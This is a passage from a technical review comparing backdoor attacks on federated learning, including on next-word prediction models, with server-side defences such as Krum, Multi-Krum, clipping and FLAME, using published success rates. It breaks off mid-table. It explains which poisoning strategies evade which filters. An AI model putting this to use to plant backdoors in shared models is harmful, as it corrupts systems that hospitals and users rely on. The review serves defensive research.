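Distance alone is also a poor guide to what an update does. Subramanian and colleagues note that Krum reduces each update to a single number, so it can miss changes concentrated in particular layers. Two updates at the same distance from the centre get similar scores even if one changes weights throughout the model and the other changes only those the backdoor depends on.

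#### One accepted update is enough

When Krum selects a malicious update, that update alone determines the next global model. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* reports an experiment with ten clients in which the attacker scaled the malicious part of its update by a factor of only 2. Krum selected the attacker's update in 26 of 40 rounds, which was enough for the attack to succeed.

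Under Multi-Krum, one accepted update is enough to insert the backdoor only if X lies within s/q of G, or if the backdoor already works when G has moved only part of the way to X. Otherwise the attacker needs several accepted updates, which it may never get in a deployment with millions of phones.

In a small group of hospitals or banks, the attacker may take part in every round. With an allowance of 0.29 units per round, it could cover the 1.5 units to the original X in six rounds if honest training did not push back. A rejection would delay it by only one round, because Multi-Krum keeps no record of which clients it has rejected.

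## What experiments measured against Krum, Multi-Krum and clipping

In theory, constrain-and-scale can succeed or fail against either defence, and experiments have found both. Its success rates range from about 3% to more than 99% under Multi-Krum, and from 0% to 100% under plain Krum. The studies differ in their attackers, data and server settings, so these rates are hard to interpret without knowing each study's design.

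### Multi-Krum: 99.5% in one study and 3% in another

Subramanian and colleagues tested constrain-and-scale on non-IID CIFAR-10 data with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. Three of those ten were malicious, and the server set f, the number of malicious clients it allows for, to 3. Each run lasted 100 rounds and started from a global model that honest clients had already trained for some time.

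In the final round, constrain-and-scale had an attack success rate of 99.54% under Multi-Krum, with main-task accuracy at 92.99%. Under Krum its success rate was lower, at 75.99%, but main-task accuracy fell to 71.31%. Both rules stopped plain scaling, which enlarges the attacker's update without constraining it. Its success rate was 98.52% on an undefended server but only 5.35% under Multi-Krum and 7.91% under Krum. Krum-Proxy, the paper's new attack, did better than constrain-and-scale against both defences.

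The accuracy figures are surprisingly high. With plain scaling under Multi-Krum, a model with only about 270,000 weights reached 94.44% on CIFAR-10, even though the data was unevenly divided. In *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021), a network with ten times as many weights reached 92.2% with no attack. The attacks can still be compared with each other because they all used the same set-up, but the exact numbers need replication.

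Zhuang and colleagues got the opposite result on the same dataset. They also used 100 clients, with ten per round, but only one of the ten was malicious, and each client held a random sample of the images (IID data). The server allowed for two attackers and averaged four of the ten updates. The attack was the constraint-loss variant, which penalises the malicious model's distance from the global model G.

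Zhuang and colleagues tried three penalty strengths. On an undefended server, the attack success rate was 92.7% with the weakest penalty, 83.4% with the middle one and 3.8% with the strongest. Under Multi-Krum, it was between 3.1% and 3.2% at every strength, and the server accepted none of the malicious updates. A rate of about 3% means the backdoor was absent, since even a clean model sometimes gives the attacker's label by mistake. They count any rate below 10% as a failed attack.

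### How many malicious updates got through

Subramanian and colleagues also counted how often the server accepted malicious updates. Each attack sent three malicious updates in each of 100 rounds. Multi-Krum accepted 62 of the 300 updates (20.7%) from a baseline attack and 175 (58.3%) from their new one. They do not name the baseline, which could be plain scaling or constrain-and-scale.

The baseline is almost certainly constrain-and-scale. One scaled update can be enough to install a backdoor, so plain scaling is unlikely to have finished at 5.35% if 62 of its updates had entered the average. The Krum results also fit. Krum selected a malicious update from the baseline in nine rounds, and constrain-and-scale kept its success rate above 90% in 24 rounds. If the two are the same attack, each selection kept the backdoor working for nearly three rounds on average, which is plausible.

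On this reading, Multi-Krum rejected four out of five malicious updates, but the server still accepted an average of 0.62 per round. Over 100 rounds, this was enough for the backdoor to reach 99.54%.

Dao and colleagues measured a similar acceptance rate but a much weaker backdoor. Their version of Multi-Krum takes the number of malicious updates in each round as an input, which a real server would not have, and discards exactly that many updates. They tested it on CIFAR-10 against clients that poisoned their data with a fixed pixel pattern and did not scale their updates. Multi-Krum accepted 17% of the malicious updates, and the attack success rate averaged 12.2%.

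The number of attackers may explain much of this difference. In Dao and colleagues' rounds, an average of one client in ten was malicious, so the server accepted about 0.17 malicious updates per round, just over a quarter of the number in the other study. The acceptance rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether a backdoor will take hold, which also depends on how many malicious updates arrive and how far each one moves the model.

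### Krum: from 0% to 100%

Nguyen and colleagues compared seven defences against constrain-and-scale on next-word prediction with Reddit posts, image classification with CIFAR-10, and intrusion detection with network traffic from household devices. In the intrusion detection task, the backdoor makes the detector treat malware as normal. Each cell below gives the attack success rate followed by main-task accuracy, both in percent.

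| Defence | What the server does | Reddit | CIFAR-10 | Device traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Averages all updates | – / 22.7 | – / 92.2 | – / 100 |
| No defence | Averages all updates | 100 / 22.6 | 81.9 / 89.8 | 100 / 100 |
| Krum | Keeps the update closest to its neighbours | 100 / 9.6 | 100 / 56.7 | 100 / 84.0 |
| FoolsGold | Gives less weight to updates that resemble each other | 0 / 22.5 | 100 / 52.3 | 100 / 99.2 |
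| Auror | Sorts updates into two groups and drops one | 100 / 22.5 | 100 / 26.1 | 100 / 96.6 |
| Adaptive federated averaging | Drops updates that differ too much from the average | 100 / 22.4 | 0 / 91.7 | 100 / 87.4 |
| Differential privacy | Clips updates and adds noise | 14.0 / 18.9 | 0 / 78.9 | 14.8 / 82.3 |
| Median | Takes the median of each weight | 0 / 22.0 | 0 / 50.1 | 0 / 87.7 |
| FLAME | Combines filtering, clipping and noise | 0 / 22.3 | 0 / 91.9 | 0 / 99.8 |

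Krum failed on all three datasets and more than halved accuracy on Reddit. On CIFAR-10, three defences raised the attack success rate from 81.9% to 100%. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these defences discard many honest updates but too few malicious ones, so malicious updates make up a larger share of those that remain.

Nguyen and colleagues report that 20% of the CIFAR-10 clients were malicious, but their detection figures suggest a lower share. On Reddit, the one update that Krum kept was malicious, and so were 9.1% of those it rejected. Ten attackers among 100 clients would produce this result, because nine of the 99 rejected updates would be malicious. The same calculation fits 25 attackers among 100 clients for device traffic (24 of 99 is 24.2%) and five among 50 for CIFAR-10 (4 of 49 is 8.2%). The shares were therefore probably about 10% for Reddit and CIFAR-10 and 25% for device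 traffic.

Krum was more effective in tests by Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Federated Learning with FLD*. Their version of constrain-and-scale leaves out the scaling, and malicious clients build up the backdoor over several rounds. Without a defence, it exceeded 96% success on all four datasets. Under Krum the results were:

- **Reddit:** 100% attack success and 19.24% main-task accuracy.
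- **CIFAR-10:** 13.94% attack success and 56.82% main-task accuracy.
- **MNIST:** 0.17% attack success and 97.46% main-task accuracy.
- **Tiny-ImageNet:** 0% attack success and 9.04% main-task accuracy.

Krum clearly succeeded only on MNIST. On Tiny-ImageNet, it stopped the backdoor but reduced main-task accuracy from 25.33% to 9.04%. On CIFAR-10, main-task accuracy fell from 88.04% to 56.82%. A model that makes so many mistakes will sometimes give the attacker's label by accident, so part of the 13.94% backdoor accuracy may not be due to the backdoor.

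Krum itself probably caused most of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10, because it keeps only one client's update each round. Nguyen and colleagues' model fell to nearly the same accuracy, 56.7%, even though their backdoor worked every time.

The two papers agree with the 2018 test that Krum fails on Reddit data. They disagree about images.

### Rare inputs and optimised triggers

Wang and colleagues tested backdoors that work on rare inputs. On CIFAR-10, the attacker wanted the model to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. On a dataset of tweets, the attacker wanted it to classify positive tweets about the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. Ten clients took part in each round, and an attacker appeared in every tenth round. Wang and colleagues plotted success rates over time but did not tabulate them, so the results are easiest to compare as passes and failures.

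The projected gradient descent attack evaded norm clipping, Krum and Multi-Krum. Krum strengthened the attack because it sometimes discarded the honest updates and kept the malicious one. Wang and colleagues had tuned the attack's distance limit carefully, so an attacker might not find a suitable limit at the first attempt.

Plain data poisoning did less well. It got past clipping, since the attacker could add some of the backdoor in each round it joined, but on CIFAR-10 both Krum and Multi-Krum usually rejected it because training with no limit on distance moved the model too far. On the tweets, the poisoned update was close enough to the others for Multi-Krum to accept it, but not for Krum.

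Krum and Multi-Krum also rejected honest clients with unusual data. Wang and colleagues gave correctly labelled Southwest pictures to ten honest clients, and Krum never selected any of those clients. Multi-Krum selected them only when several appeared in the same round, probably because their updates were close to one another.

Dao and colleagues tested rare-input backdoors and other kinds of backdoor on the same servers. A random tenth of all clients were malicious, and they poisoned their data whenever the server selected them. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack. The A3FL and IBA attacks optimise the trigger, while the fixed pattern does not change.

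| Backdoor | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, Krum | CIFAR-10, clipping | Handwriting, no defence | Handwriting, Krum | Handwriting, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pixel pattern | 58.2 | 5.1 | 48.9 | 65.2 | 0.2 | 66.9 |
| Pattern split among clients | 37.8 | 1.8 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Rare inputs | 46.6 | 32.5 | 46.8 | 91.6 | 96.5 | 93.8 |
| Optimised trigger (A3FL) | 96.9 | 31.9 | 90.0 | 60.1 | 3.4 | 64.7 |
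| Optimised trigger (IBA) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97.6 | 100 | 98.0 |

Krum stopped the fixed pattern on both datasets but reduced the rare-input backdoor only on CIFAR-10. On the handwriting dataset, that backdoor was slightly more successful under Krum than with no defence. Clipping had little effect on any attack except the split pattern on CIFAR-10.

The IBA results overstate the effect of poisoning. Dao and colleagues found that optimised triggers could fool the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before any client had poisoned it. Such a trigger is partly an adversarial example, and a server can't remove a model's weakness to adversarial examples by screening updates.

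### Clipping stops one large update but not many small ones

In Dao and colleagues' single-round attack, all the malicious clients submitted scaled updates carrying the fixed pixel pattern. Clipping reduced the attack success rate from 99.4% to 0% on CIFAR-10 and from 87.6% to 0.5% on handwriting. Clipping had hardly affected the repeated attack with the same pattern. These results fit *RoFL*'s conclusion that norm limits mainly prevent single-shot attacks.

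On CIFAR-10, Krum nearly eliminated the repeated attack, but the single-round attack averaged 75.8%. According to Dao and colleagues, the scaled updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other, which made Krum more likely to select them.

This also suggests why plain scaling failed against Krum in Subramanian and colleagues' experiment. With three attackers, only two of the five neighbours that count towards each attacker's score can be other attackers, so a distant update still gets a bad score. All five can be attackers if there are six or more, however far they are from everyone else. Dao and colleagues' attacker controlled ten clients on CIFAR-10.

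On the handwriting data, Krum held the single-round attack to 0.6%. The malicious clients held handwriting from different people, so their scaled updates may have been too far apart to help each other, but Dao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Results for clipping with added noise also conflict. Nguyen and colleagues found that it reduced constrain-and-scale's success rate to 14.0% on Reddit and 0% on CIFAR-10, while Lin and colleagues still measured 99.72% and 98.36%. Lin and colleagues probably used a looser bound or less noise, since the defence lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 88.04% to 85.74% in their test, compared with a drop from 89.8% to 78.9% in Nguyen and colleagues' test. Lin and colleagues also left the scaling out of their attack, so there may have been little for the server to clip.

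In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on device-traffic data, the effect of clipping depended heavily on the fixed bound. A bound of 0.5 stopped the backdoor but reduced main-task accuracy to 0%. With a bound of 10, the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time when at least 35% of the malicious clients' data were poisoned. Sun and colleagues had earlier found a bound that stopped their attack with almost no loss of main-task accuracy.

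### The main results side by side

The table puts the main results together. A dash means that the study gives no main-task accuracy alongside that result.

| Study | Attack | Defence | Attackers per round | Data | Attack success (%) | Main-task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subramanian and colleagues | Constrain-and-scale | Multi-Krum, f = 3 | 3 of 10 | CIFAR-10, non-IID | 99.5 | 93.0 |
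| Subramanian and colleagues | Constrain-and-scale | Krum, f = 3 | 3 of 10 | CIFAR-10, non-IID | 76.0 | 71.3 |
| Subramanian and colleagues | Plain scaling | Multi-Krum, f = 3 | 3 of 10 | CIFAR-10, non-IID | 5.4 | 94.4 |
| Subramanian and colleagues | Plain scaling | Krum, f = 3 | 3 of 10 | CIFAR-10, non-IID | 7.9 | 84.0 |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Constraint loss | Multi-Krum, f = 2, q = 4 | 1 of 10 | CIFAR-10, IID | 3.1 to 3.2 | – |
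| Nguyen and colleagues | Constrain-and-scale | Krum | Probably 10% | Reddit, by user | 100 | 9.6 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Constrain-and-scale | Krum | 10% or 20% | CIFAR-10, random split | 100 | 56.7 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Constrain-and-scale | Krum | Probably 25% | Device traffic | 100 | 84.0 |
| Lin and colleagues | Constrain-and-scale without scaling | Krum | Under half | Reddit, by user | 100 | 19.2 |
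| Lin and colleagues | Constrain-and-scale without scaling | Krum | Under half | CIFAR-10, non-IID | 13.9 | 56.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | Projected gradient descent, rare inputs | Clipping, Krum or Multi-Krum | 1 of 10, every tenth round | CIFAR-10, non-IID | Passed all three | – |
| Wang and colleagues | Data poisoning, rare inputs | Clipping, Krum or Multi-Krum | 1 of 10, every tenth round | CIFAR-10, non-IID | Passed only clipping | – |
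| Dao and colleagues | Scaled pixel pattern, one round | Krum | All 10 malicious clients | CIFAR-10, non-IID | 75.8 | – |
| Dao and colleagues | Scaled pixel pattern, one round | Clipping | All 10 malicious clients | CIFAR-10, non-IID | 0 | – |
| Dao and colleagues | Unscaled pixel pattern, repeated | Krum | 1 of 10 on average | CIFAR-10, non-IID | 5.1 | – |
| Dao and colleagues | Unscaled pixel pattern, repeated | Clipping | 1 of 10 on average | CIFAR-10, non-IID | 48.9 | – |
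| Dao and colleagues | Unscaled pixel pattern, repeated | Multi-Krum, told the true f | 1 of 10 on average | CIFAR-10, non-IID | 12.2 | – |

### Why the results disagree

None of these studies ran constrain-and-scale against Multi-Krum while changing one condition at a time. Comparisons within a single paper support some of the possible explanations, and the others are untested inferences.

#### What the penalty kept the model close to

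In Zhuang and colleagues' experiment with the strongest penalty, the malicious model almost certainly stayed close to G, because it had no working backdoor even on an undefended server. If the honest updates had been scattered around G, the malicious update would have been closer to them than they were to one another, and Multi-Krum would have accepted it. Multi-Krum never accepted it, so the honest updates had probably moved away from G in a similar direction, which is likely when the data are IID.

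The same paper's main attack poisons only a few layers and stays close to honest models. With the same data and Multi-Krum settings, and again one attacker per round, the server accepted 94.2% of the attacker's updates and the attack success rate was 95.1%. A lone attacker can therefore get past Multi-Krum on IID data, so neither the single attacker nor the IID data alone explains why the constraint-loss attack failed. A better explanation is that the constraint-loss attack stays close to G instead of to honest models, although the two attacks also differ in how many layers they change.

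This may also explain Subramanian and colleagues' success, but that inference is untested. Their constrain-and-scale baseline limits the length and direction of malicious updates relative to a reference they don't specify. If the reference was an honest update, the malicious updates could have followed the shared movement.

#### The number of attackers

Subramanian and colleagues had three attackers per round, while Zhuang and colleagues had one. Collusion could explain much of the gap, but none of these studies tested this for constrain-and-scale under Multi-Krum.

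The evidence suggests that more attackers help but aren't always necessary. When Lin and colleagues increased the number of attackers from one to four in ten on CIFAR-10, with no defense on the server, the success rate after ten rounds of attack rose from 69.05% to 85.54%. Subramanian and colleagues varied the number of attackers under Krum and Multi-Krum, but only for their own attack, which had a success rate of at least 98% with one, two or three attackers.

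#### Uneven data

Multi-Krum should accept more poisoned updates when the data is non-IID. Zhuang and colleagues tested this with ordinary data poisoning. The acceptance rate rose from 0.5% on IID data to 10.1% on non-IID data for one image network and from 0% to 3.0% for another, but stayed at 0% for a smaller network trained on pictures of clothing. These increases alone are far too small to explain a difference between 3% and 99%, unless non-IID data helps constrained updates much more than ordinary poisoned ones.

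Very uneven data can also hinder the attacker. In the two most uneven settings Zhuang and colleagues tried, their main attack stopped working under Multi-Krum. Main-task accuracy was below 40%, so the model may not have been able to learn either task well.

Uneven data also do not explain why the studies disagree about Krum on images. Nguyen and colleagues attribute some of Krum's failures to non-IID data, but Krum also failed on CIFAR-10, where they describe clients as holding random sets of images (though elsewhere they call the image data non-IID). Lin and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 unevenly, which should have helped the attacker, but their attack mostly failed. They also left out the scaling, but that should not have weakened the attack against Krum.

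The timing of the attack is another possible explanation. Nguyen and colleagues ran at least some of their constrain-and-scale tests close to convergence, when honest updates have little movement in common and Krum is easiest to fool. The two papers don't include a comparison that would settle the question.

#### The server's settings

Averaging more updates makes it easier for a malicious one to get in, and comparisons in three studies support this. In Subramanian and colleagues' tests, constrain-and-scale reached 76.0% under Krum and 99.5% under Multi-Krum. Dao and colleagues' fixed pattern rose from 5.1% under Krum to 12.2% under Multi-Krum, and A3FL rose from 31.9% to 60.5%. Wang and colleagues' poisoned tweets passed Multi-Krum but not Krum.

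Zhuang and colleagues' server was strict, averaging only four of ten updates. Random selection would still have accepted 40% of the malicious updates, so they must have scored consistently poorly. We can't tell whether a server that averaged seven would have accepted some of them, because the acceptance rate doesn't show how badly they ranked. Subramanian and colleagues don't report q, so the two servers can't be compared directly.

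The choice of f matters less to this disagreement because both servers used an f at least as large as the actual number of attackers. None of these studies tested constrain-and-scale against Multi-Krum with f set too low.

#### The type of backdoor

Dao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence here because they changed the backdoor while keeping the server and the share of malicious clients the same. Under Krum, the attack success rate on handwriting was 0.2% with the fixed pattern and 96.5% with rare inputs. Without a defence, the rates were 65.2% and 91.6%, so most of the gap appeared only under Krum.

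In all five of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the attack using rare inputs weakened as more honest clients held correctly labelled examples of those inputs, but it remained fairly strong when honest clients held half of these examples.

This helps explain why Wang and colleagues' attacks did so well. It probably doesn't explain why Subramanian and colleagues disagree with Zhuang and colleagues, because both groups added a trigger to ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

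#### Final and average success

Subramanian and colleagues take their main figures from the last round, but a single round can be misleading under Krum. Constrain-and-scale's success rate was 75.99% in the last round, but it averaged 92.2% after the backdoor first took hold, with a standard deviation of 13.1 points. The final main-task accuracy of 71.31% was also unusually low, since it fell below 75% in only 11 rounds.

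An average success rate can hide a backdoor that works only briefly. Dao and colleagues tested a defence that reverses the learning rate for weights on which clients disagree. Against the fixed pattern on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate averaged 11.3% over the last 30 rounds but peaked at 100%. This attack succeeded by the 2018 standard, which requires only one successful round. The choice of measure could therefore change whether several of these attacks count as successful, but not Zhuang and colleagues' constraint-loss attack, because Multi-Krum accepted none of its updates.

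## Whether combined defences stop the attack, and what they cost

Multi-Krum and norm clipping have different weaknesses, so a server might do better by combining a selection rule like Multi-Krum with clipping and random noise. Selection limits how far a malicious update can be from the honest ones and in what direction. Clipping limits its length, and noise obscures any small change that remains.

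Combining Multi-Krum with norm clipping can protect the model less than clipping alone. Suppose three of the ten clients in the toy example are attackers who submit identical updates. Under Multi-Krum alone, they can move the model up to 1.31 units. If the server also clips the seven selected updates to length 2, the typical honest length, the limit falls to 6/7, or 0.86 units. But if the server clips all ten updates to length 2 and averages them without selection, the limit is 0.6 units. Multi-Krum raises the attackers' share of the average because it accepts all three malicious updates and rejects three honest ones. A filter helps only if it rejects a larger share of the malicious updates than of the honest ones.

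### FLAME's three steps

FLAME combines clustering, clipping and noise. Nguyen and colleagues designed the clustering step to remove the most harmful models, and clipping and noise to handle the rest. In their own tests, FLAME reduced constrain-and-scale's success rate to 0%.

In FLAME's clustering step, the server measures the angle between every pair of submitted models. It then runs HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points without a preset number of groups. The server accepts only a group that includes more than half of the clients and rejects every model outside it. In a round of ten clients, the group must include at least six.

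Some older defences always split the updates into two groups and drop the smaller one, which discards honest updates when nobody is attacking. An attacker can also fool these defences by having some malicious clients send random models as decoys. The decoys form the smaller group, and the backdoored models stay in the larger group with the honest ones.

Nguyen and colleagues say that scaling an update can't affect this step because it doesn't change the update's direction. That is true if the step compares updates, but their published algorithm compares whole models, and scaling an update does change the direction of the resulting model. The difference matters near convergence, when honest updates are almost perpendicular to one another and a malicious update that is perpendicular to them all doesn't stand out. Whole models point in nearly the same direction, so one produced by a heavily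 scaled update does stand out.

To clip updates, the server takes the median length of all updates, including those it has rejected, and shortens any accepted update longer than the median to that length. As long as most clients are honest, attackers can't push the median above the length of the longest honest update. This limit also falls as honest updates get shorter during training.

Finally, the server averages the accepted updates and adds independent random noise to every weight. The standard deviation of the noise is

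σ = λ × S

where S is the median length and λ is a small constant. Nguyen and colleagues used λ = 0.001 for images and word prediction, and 0.01 for network traffic. Sun and colleagues had no such formula for their weak noise.

Nguyen and colleagues also built a cruder combination on CIFAR-10 from two-group clustering, a fixed clipping bound of 1 and fixed noise of 0.01. The backdoor still worked 51.9% of the time, and main-task accuracy was 60.2%. With FLAME, the backdoor worked 0% of the time and accuracy was 89.9%.

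### How much noise it takes

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether clustering and clipping reduce the noise a server needs to add. They used traffic from household devices, with 100 clients in each round, 40 of them malicious. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by main-task accuracy, both in percent.

| Noise (σ) | Noise alone | Clustering and noise | Clustering, clipping and noise |
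|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 80.5 | 0 / 100 |
| 0.08 | 3.5 / 66.7 | 0 / 66.7 | 0 / 100 |
| 0.10 | 0 / 54.2 | 0 / 66.1 | 0 / 87.6 |

With noise alone, the server had to add so much that accuracy fell to 54.2%. With all three steps, a tenth of that noise was enough and accuracy stayed at 100%.

The noise may not have been necessary. The table has no row for zero noise, and in the separate comparison of defences on this dataset, FLAME's clustering let through only honest models, so clustering may have stopped the attack by itself. Clipping made no difference to the attack's success rate here, but it greatly improved accuracy.

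Another of their tests gives better evidence for the later steps, clipping and noise. Eighty of 200 clients were malicious, and each poisoned a different share of its data, between 5% and 20%, so that no clear gap separated malicious models from honest ones. About two-thirds of the models that clustering accepted were malicious. The attack succeeded every time against clustering alone, but never when clipping and noise were added. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a malicious model this close to the honest ones carries a weaker backdoor, which the noise can remove.

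#### What the proof covers

FLAME's formula for λ comes from differential privacy:

λ = (1/ε) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

A training procedure is differentially private if changing one example in its data multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small extra probability δ. Nguyen and colleagues apply this definition to poisoned data, reasoning that if training gives almost the same model with and without the poison, the model has no backdoor.

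The amount of noise needed depends on how much the model can change when the data change, which the server can't measure without seeing the data. FLAME uses the median update length instead. To justify this, Nguyen and colleagues prove that longer weight vectors and larger changes of angle make a model more sensitive, but only for linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs. They acknowledge that nobody has a proof for deep networks, even when one party holds all the data, and rely on experiments instead.

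The values of ε are also very large, at 395 for device traffic, 3,705 for images and 4,191 for word prediction. Even at 395, e^ε is more than 10^171, so the definition allows the clean and poisoned models to differ in almost any way. The noise may still remove backdoors in practice, but the theorem gives no meaningful guarantee of this at these settings.

### An attack that breaks FLAME

Fenaux and colleagues tested FLAME in September 2025 against an attacker who knows the defence and its settings and sees every honest update before submitting its own. They count a defence as broken when the attack success rate passes 50%. On CIFAR-10, two malicious clients out of 20 broke FLAME, with an attack success rate of 55.6% and main-task accuracy of 82.2%. With eight malicious clients, the attack success rate rose to 98.3%.

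One criticism of FLAME is that its steps have overlapping strengths. Clustering detects updates that point in unusual directions, clipping shrinks long ones, and noise works against a small number of attackers. None of them deals well with small changes that several clients make together.

FLAME still resisted the attack better than most of the rules tested. A single malicious client was enough to defeat either plain Krum or norm clipping, with attack success above 90%. Defeating FLAME took four malicious clients on non-IID CIFAR-10 data and eight on handwritten digits.

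The result doesn't contradict Nguyen and colleagues' measurements, because their attacker also knew the defence but had to estimate what honest models looked like. As with Krum, the test shows that the defence has no worst-case guarantee. It doesn't measure how often a less informed attacker would succeed.

### Adding a clean-up step

Fenaux and colleagues propose combining a filter with a defence that removes backdoors after averaging by training the model a little more on clean data. The filter can easily detect a backdoor that requires a large change to the model, while the extra training more easily erases one that requires only a small change. They hope that any backdoor small enough to pass the filter will be too weak to survive the extra training.

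In their clean-up step, the server fine-tunes the averaged model on 2,000 clean images, 4% of the training set, using a learning rate that starts high. An existing version of this method often destroyed models trained by federated learning, so they also limit the size of each training step. The server doesn't need to know the trigger. It trains for 100 passes and keeps the version with the best accuracy on clean data.

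The table shows the effect of adding fine-tuning to other defences on CIFAR-10. Multi-Metrics is a filter that combines three measures of distance between models. The last two columns give the result with eight malicious clients, or with the number that defeated the combined defence.

| Defence | Malicious clients needed alone | Needed with fine-tuning | Attack success with fine-tuning (%) | Main-task accuracy (%) |
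|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7 | 74.9 |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9 | 76.0 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5 | 79.6 |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9 | 83.5 |

Adding fine-tuning to FLAME cut the success rate with eight attackers from 98.3% to 13.7%. It also lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 74.9%, compared with 84.6% for an undefended model. The combination with Multi-Metrics counts as unbroken, but the backdoor still worked on more than a third of the trigger images. It would hardly count as safe by the 2018 standard, under which one successful round is enough.

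Fine-tuning helped norm clipping least. A server that clips still includes every malicious update, and four clients together could build a backdoor strong enough to survive fine-tuning. The experiments don't cover Multi-Krum.

Fenaux and colleagues say they tested constrain-and-scale against their three best combinations of defences, but their results table has no row for it. The closest attack in the table is model replacement, which had a success rate of 3.9% against FLAME with fine-tuning and 21.7% against Krum with fine-tuning.

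The claim that no attacker could do better assumes that a backdoor's distance from the honest average determines how hard it is to remove. But two backdoors at the same distance can differ in how hard they are to remove, depending on which weights they use. An attacker might therefore look for one that fine-tuning doesn't remove, without moving farther from the honest updates.

The clean-up step also requires the server to hold clean data. Dao and colleagues object to such defences because federated learning is supposed to spare the server from collecting data. Fenaux and colleagues reply that the data could come from a public source, from volunteers or from one trusted client, and that 2,000 images is fewer than the average client held in their tests. This seems workable for a group of hospitals, one of which could run the server. It is harder for a service whose users' data is private and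 varied, since a small public sample may not represent that data.

### Honest clients with unusual data

A filter rejects unusual updates regardless of why they are unusual, so it can exclude honest clients. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Krum never selected the honest clients with correctly labelled Southwest pictures, and Multi-Krum rarely did. They also measured how these rejections affected the final model.

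In one experiment, 90 clients held equal shares of CIFAR-10, and one honest client also had 588 pictures of planes from the airline WOW. An attacker with mislabelled pictures of Southwest planes took part for 50 rounds. Krum kept the attacker out, but it also rejected the client with the WOW pictures, and the global model was poor at recognising WOW planes. Without a defence, the model recognised WOW planes better but also learned the backdoor.

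Noise was unfair in a similar way. As Wang and colleagues added more noise, overall accuracy fell, but accuracy on the Southwest planes that honest clients had labelled correctly fell further. A model learns a rare subject from few examples, so noise more easily disrupts what it has learned about that subject.

FLAME also rejects many honest clients. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, only 22.2% of the models that its clustering rejected on Reddit were malicious. If ten of the 100 clients were attackers, as their figures suggest, FLAME rejected about 35 honest models to remove those ten. On CIFAR-10, more than three-quarters of the rejected models were honest, and some malicious ones were still accepted.

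Most of this harm does not show up in overall accuracy. With FLAME, accuracy on Reddit was only 0.4 percentage points below that of a model trained without an attack, because the remaining clients had enough ordinary text to train the model on its main task. The loss falls on people whose writing differs from everyone else's, and their text makes up little of the test set.

### Accuracy lost with no attack

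Some robust rules reduce accuracy even when every client is honest. The median, for example, sets each weight to the middle value among the clients' models, so one extreme submission has little effect. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained their word predictor with the median and no attack, its accuracy was 16.2%, compared with 19.3% with averaging.

Rare words probably account for some of the loss. If fewer than half of the clients in a round use a word, most leave its embedding unchanged, so the median change is zero and the model learns nothing new about that word. Averaging would keep a small part of each change.

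The loss of accuracy varies widely between tasks. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, the median lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on Reddit but left the CIFAR-10 model at 50.1%. FLAME reduced accuracy much less in the same tests. On device traffic, it needed only 1.67 extra training rounds on average to reach 99% of the undefended model's accuracy. Against rare-input backdoors on CIFAR-10, however, FLAME lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 79.3%.

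### What secure aggregation hides

All these filters require the server to inspect individual updates, which can reveal clients' private data. Whoever runs the server may be able to use an update to work out whether a certain record was in the training data, or even to reconstruct training examples. Secure aggregation prevents this by revealing only the sum of the updates to the server.

One common method uses random masks that cancel out. For example, if one client has to send 5 and another has to send 3, they secretly agree on the number 100, which the first adds and the second subtracts. The server receives 105 and −97 and can't work out either original value, but the sum is still 8. In a real system, every pair of clients does this for every weight, with numbers large and random enough to hide the originals.

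Multi-Krum and FLAME's clustering can't work on masked updates in their ordinary form, because the distances between masked updates are meaningless. The server can still easily add noise to the sum of the updates. Clipping needs cryptographic proofs of each update's length, such as those in *RoFL*, because a malicious client could lie about having shortened its own update.

Operators must therefore choose between hiding updates from the server and letting it look for attackers. Dao and colleagues, for example, assume a trustworthy server that sees every update unencrypted, so their results for Krum don't apply to a system with ordinary secure aggregation.

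Krum has another privacy problem, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out. It makes one client's model the next global model and sends it to everyone, and recipients may be able to extract some of that client's data from it. Encrypting the selection doesn't prevent this. Multi-Krum reveals less about any one client because it publishes an average of several clients' models.

### Robust rules under encryption

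Researchers have since found ways to run these rules on hidden updates. Most of these methods either use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, or split each update into random-looking shares that reveal nothing on their own.

Nguyen and colleagues built a private version of FLAME that splits each update between two servers. Neither server learns anything about an individual update unless the two collude. With 100 clients and the Reddit model, one round took about six hours of server time. The researchers consider this acceptable because phones are often offline and the servers have to wait for them anyway.

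*Lancelot* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) ran Multi-Krum under homomorphic encryption. The server calculates encrypted distances and sends them to a separate key centre, which decrypts and sorts them. The centre returns an encrypted list of the selected clients, so the server can add up their updates without knowing whose they are. For 50 clients and an image model with 21 million weights, the calculation took 41 seconds without encryption and almost four days with a standard encryption library. Lancelot reduced this to just under four hours by using better algorithms and running on graphics processors. But everyone must trust the key centre, which could decrypt any update the server passed to it.

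*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) replaces a single trusted server with two or more servers, only one of which has to be honest. Each client encrypts its update, then multiplies the encrypted update by a secret number that all clients share. The servers calculate the distances between updates under encryption and decrypt only the results. The secret number enlarges every distance by the same factor, so Krum's ranking doesn't change. The servers can also check one another's calculations.

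The table compares the reported costs. The measures differ, so the rows show orders of magnitude and not a ranking.

| System | Rule | Clients | Weights in the model | Cost | Trust required |
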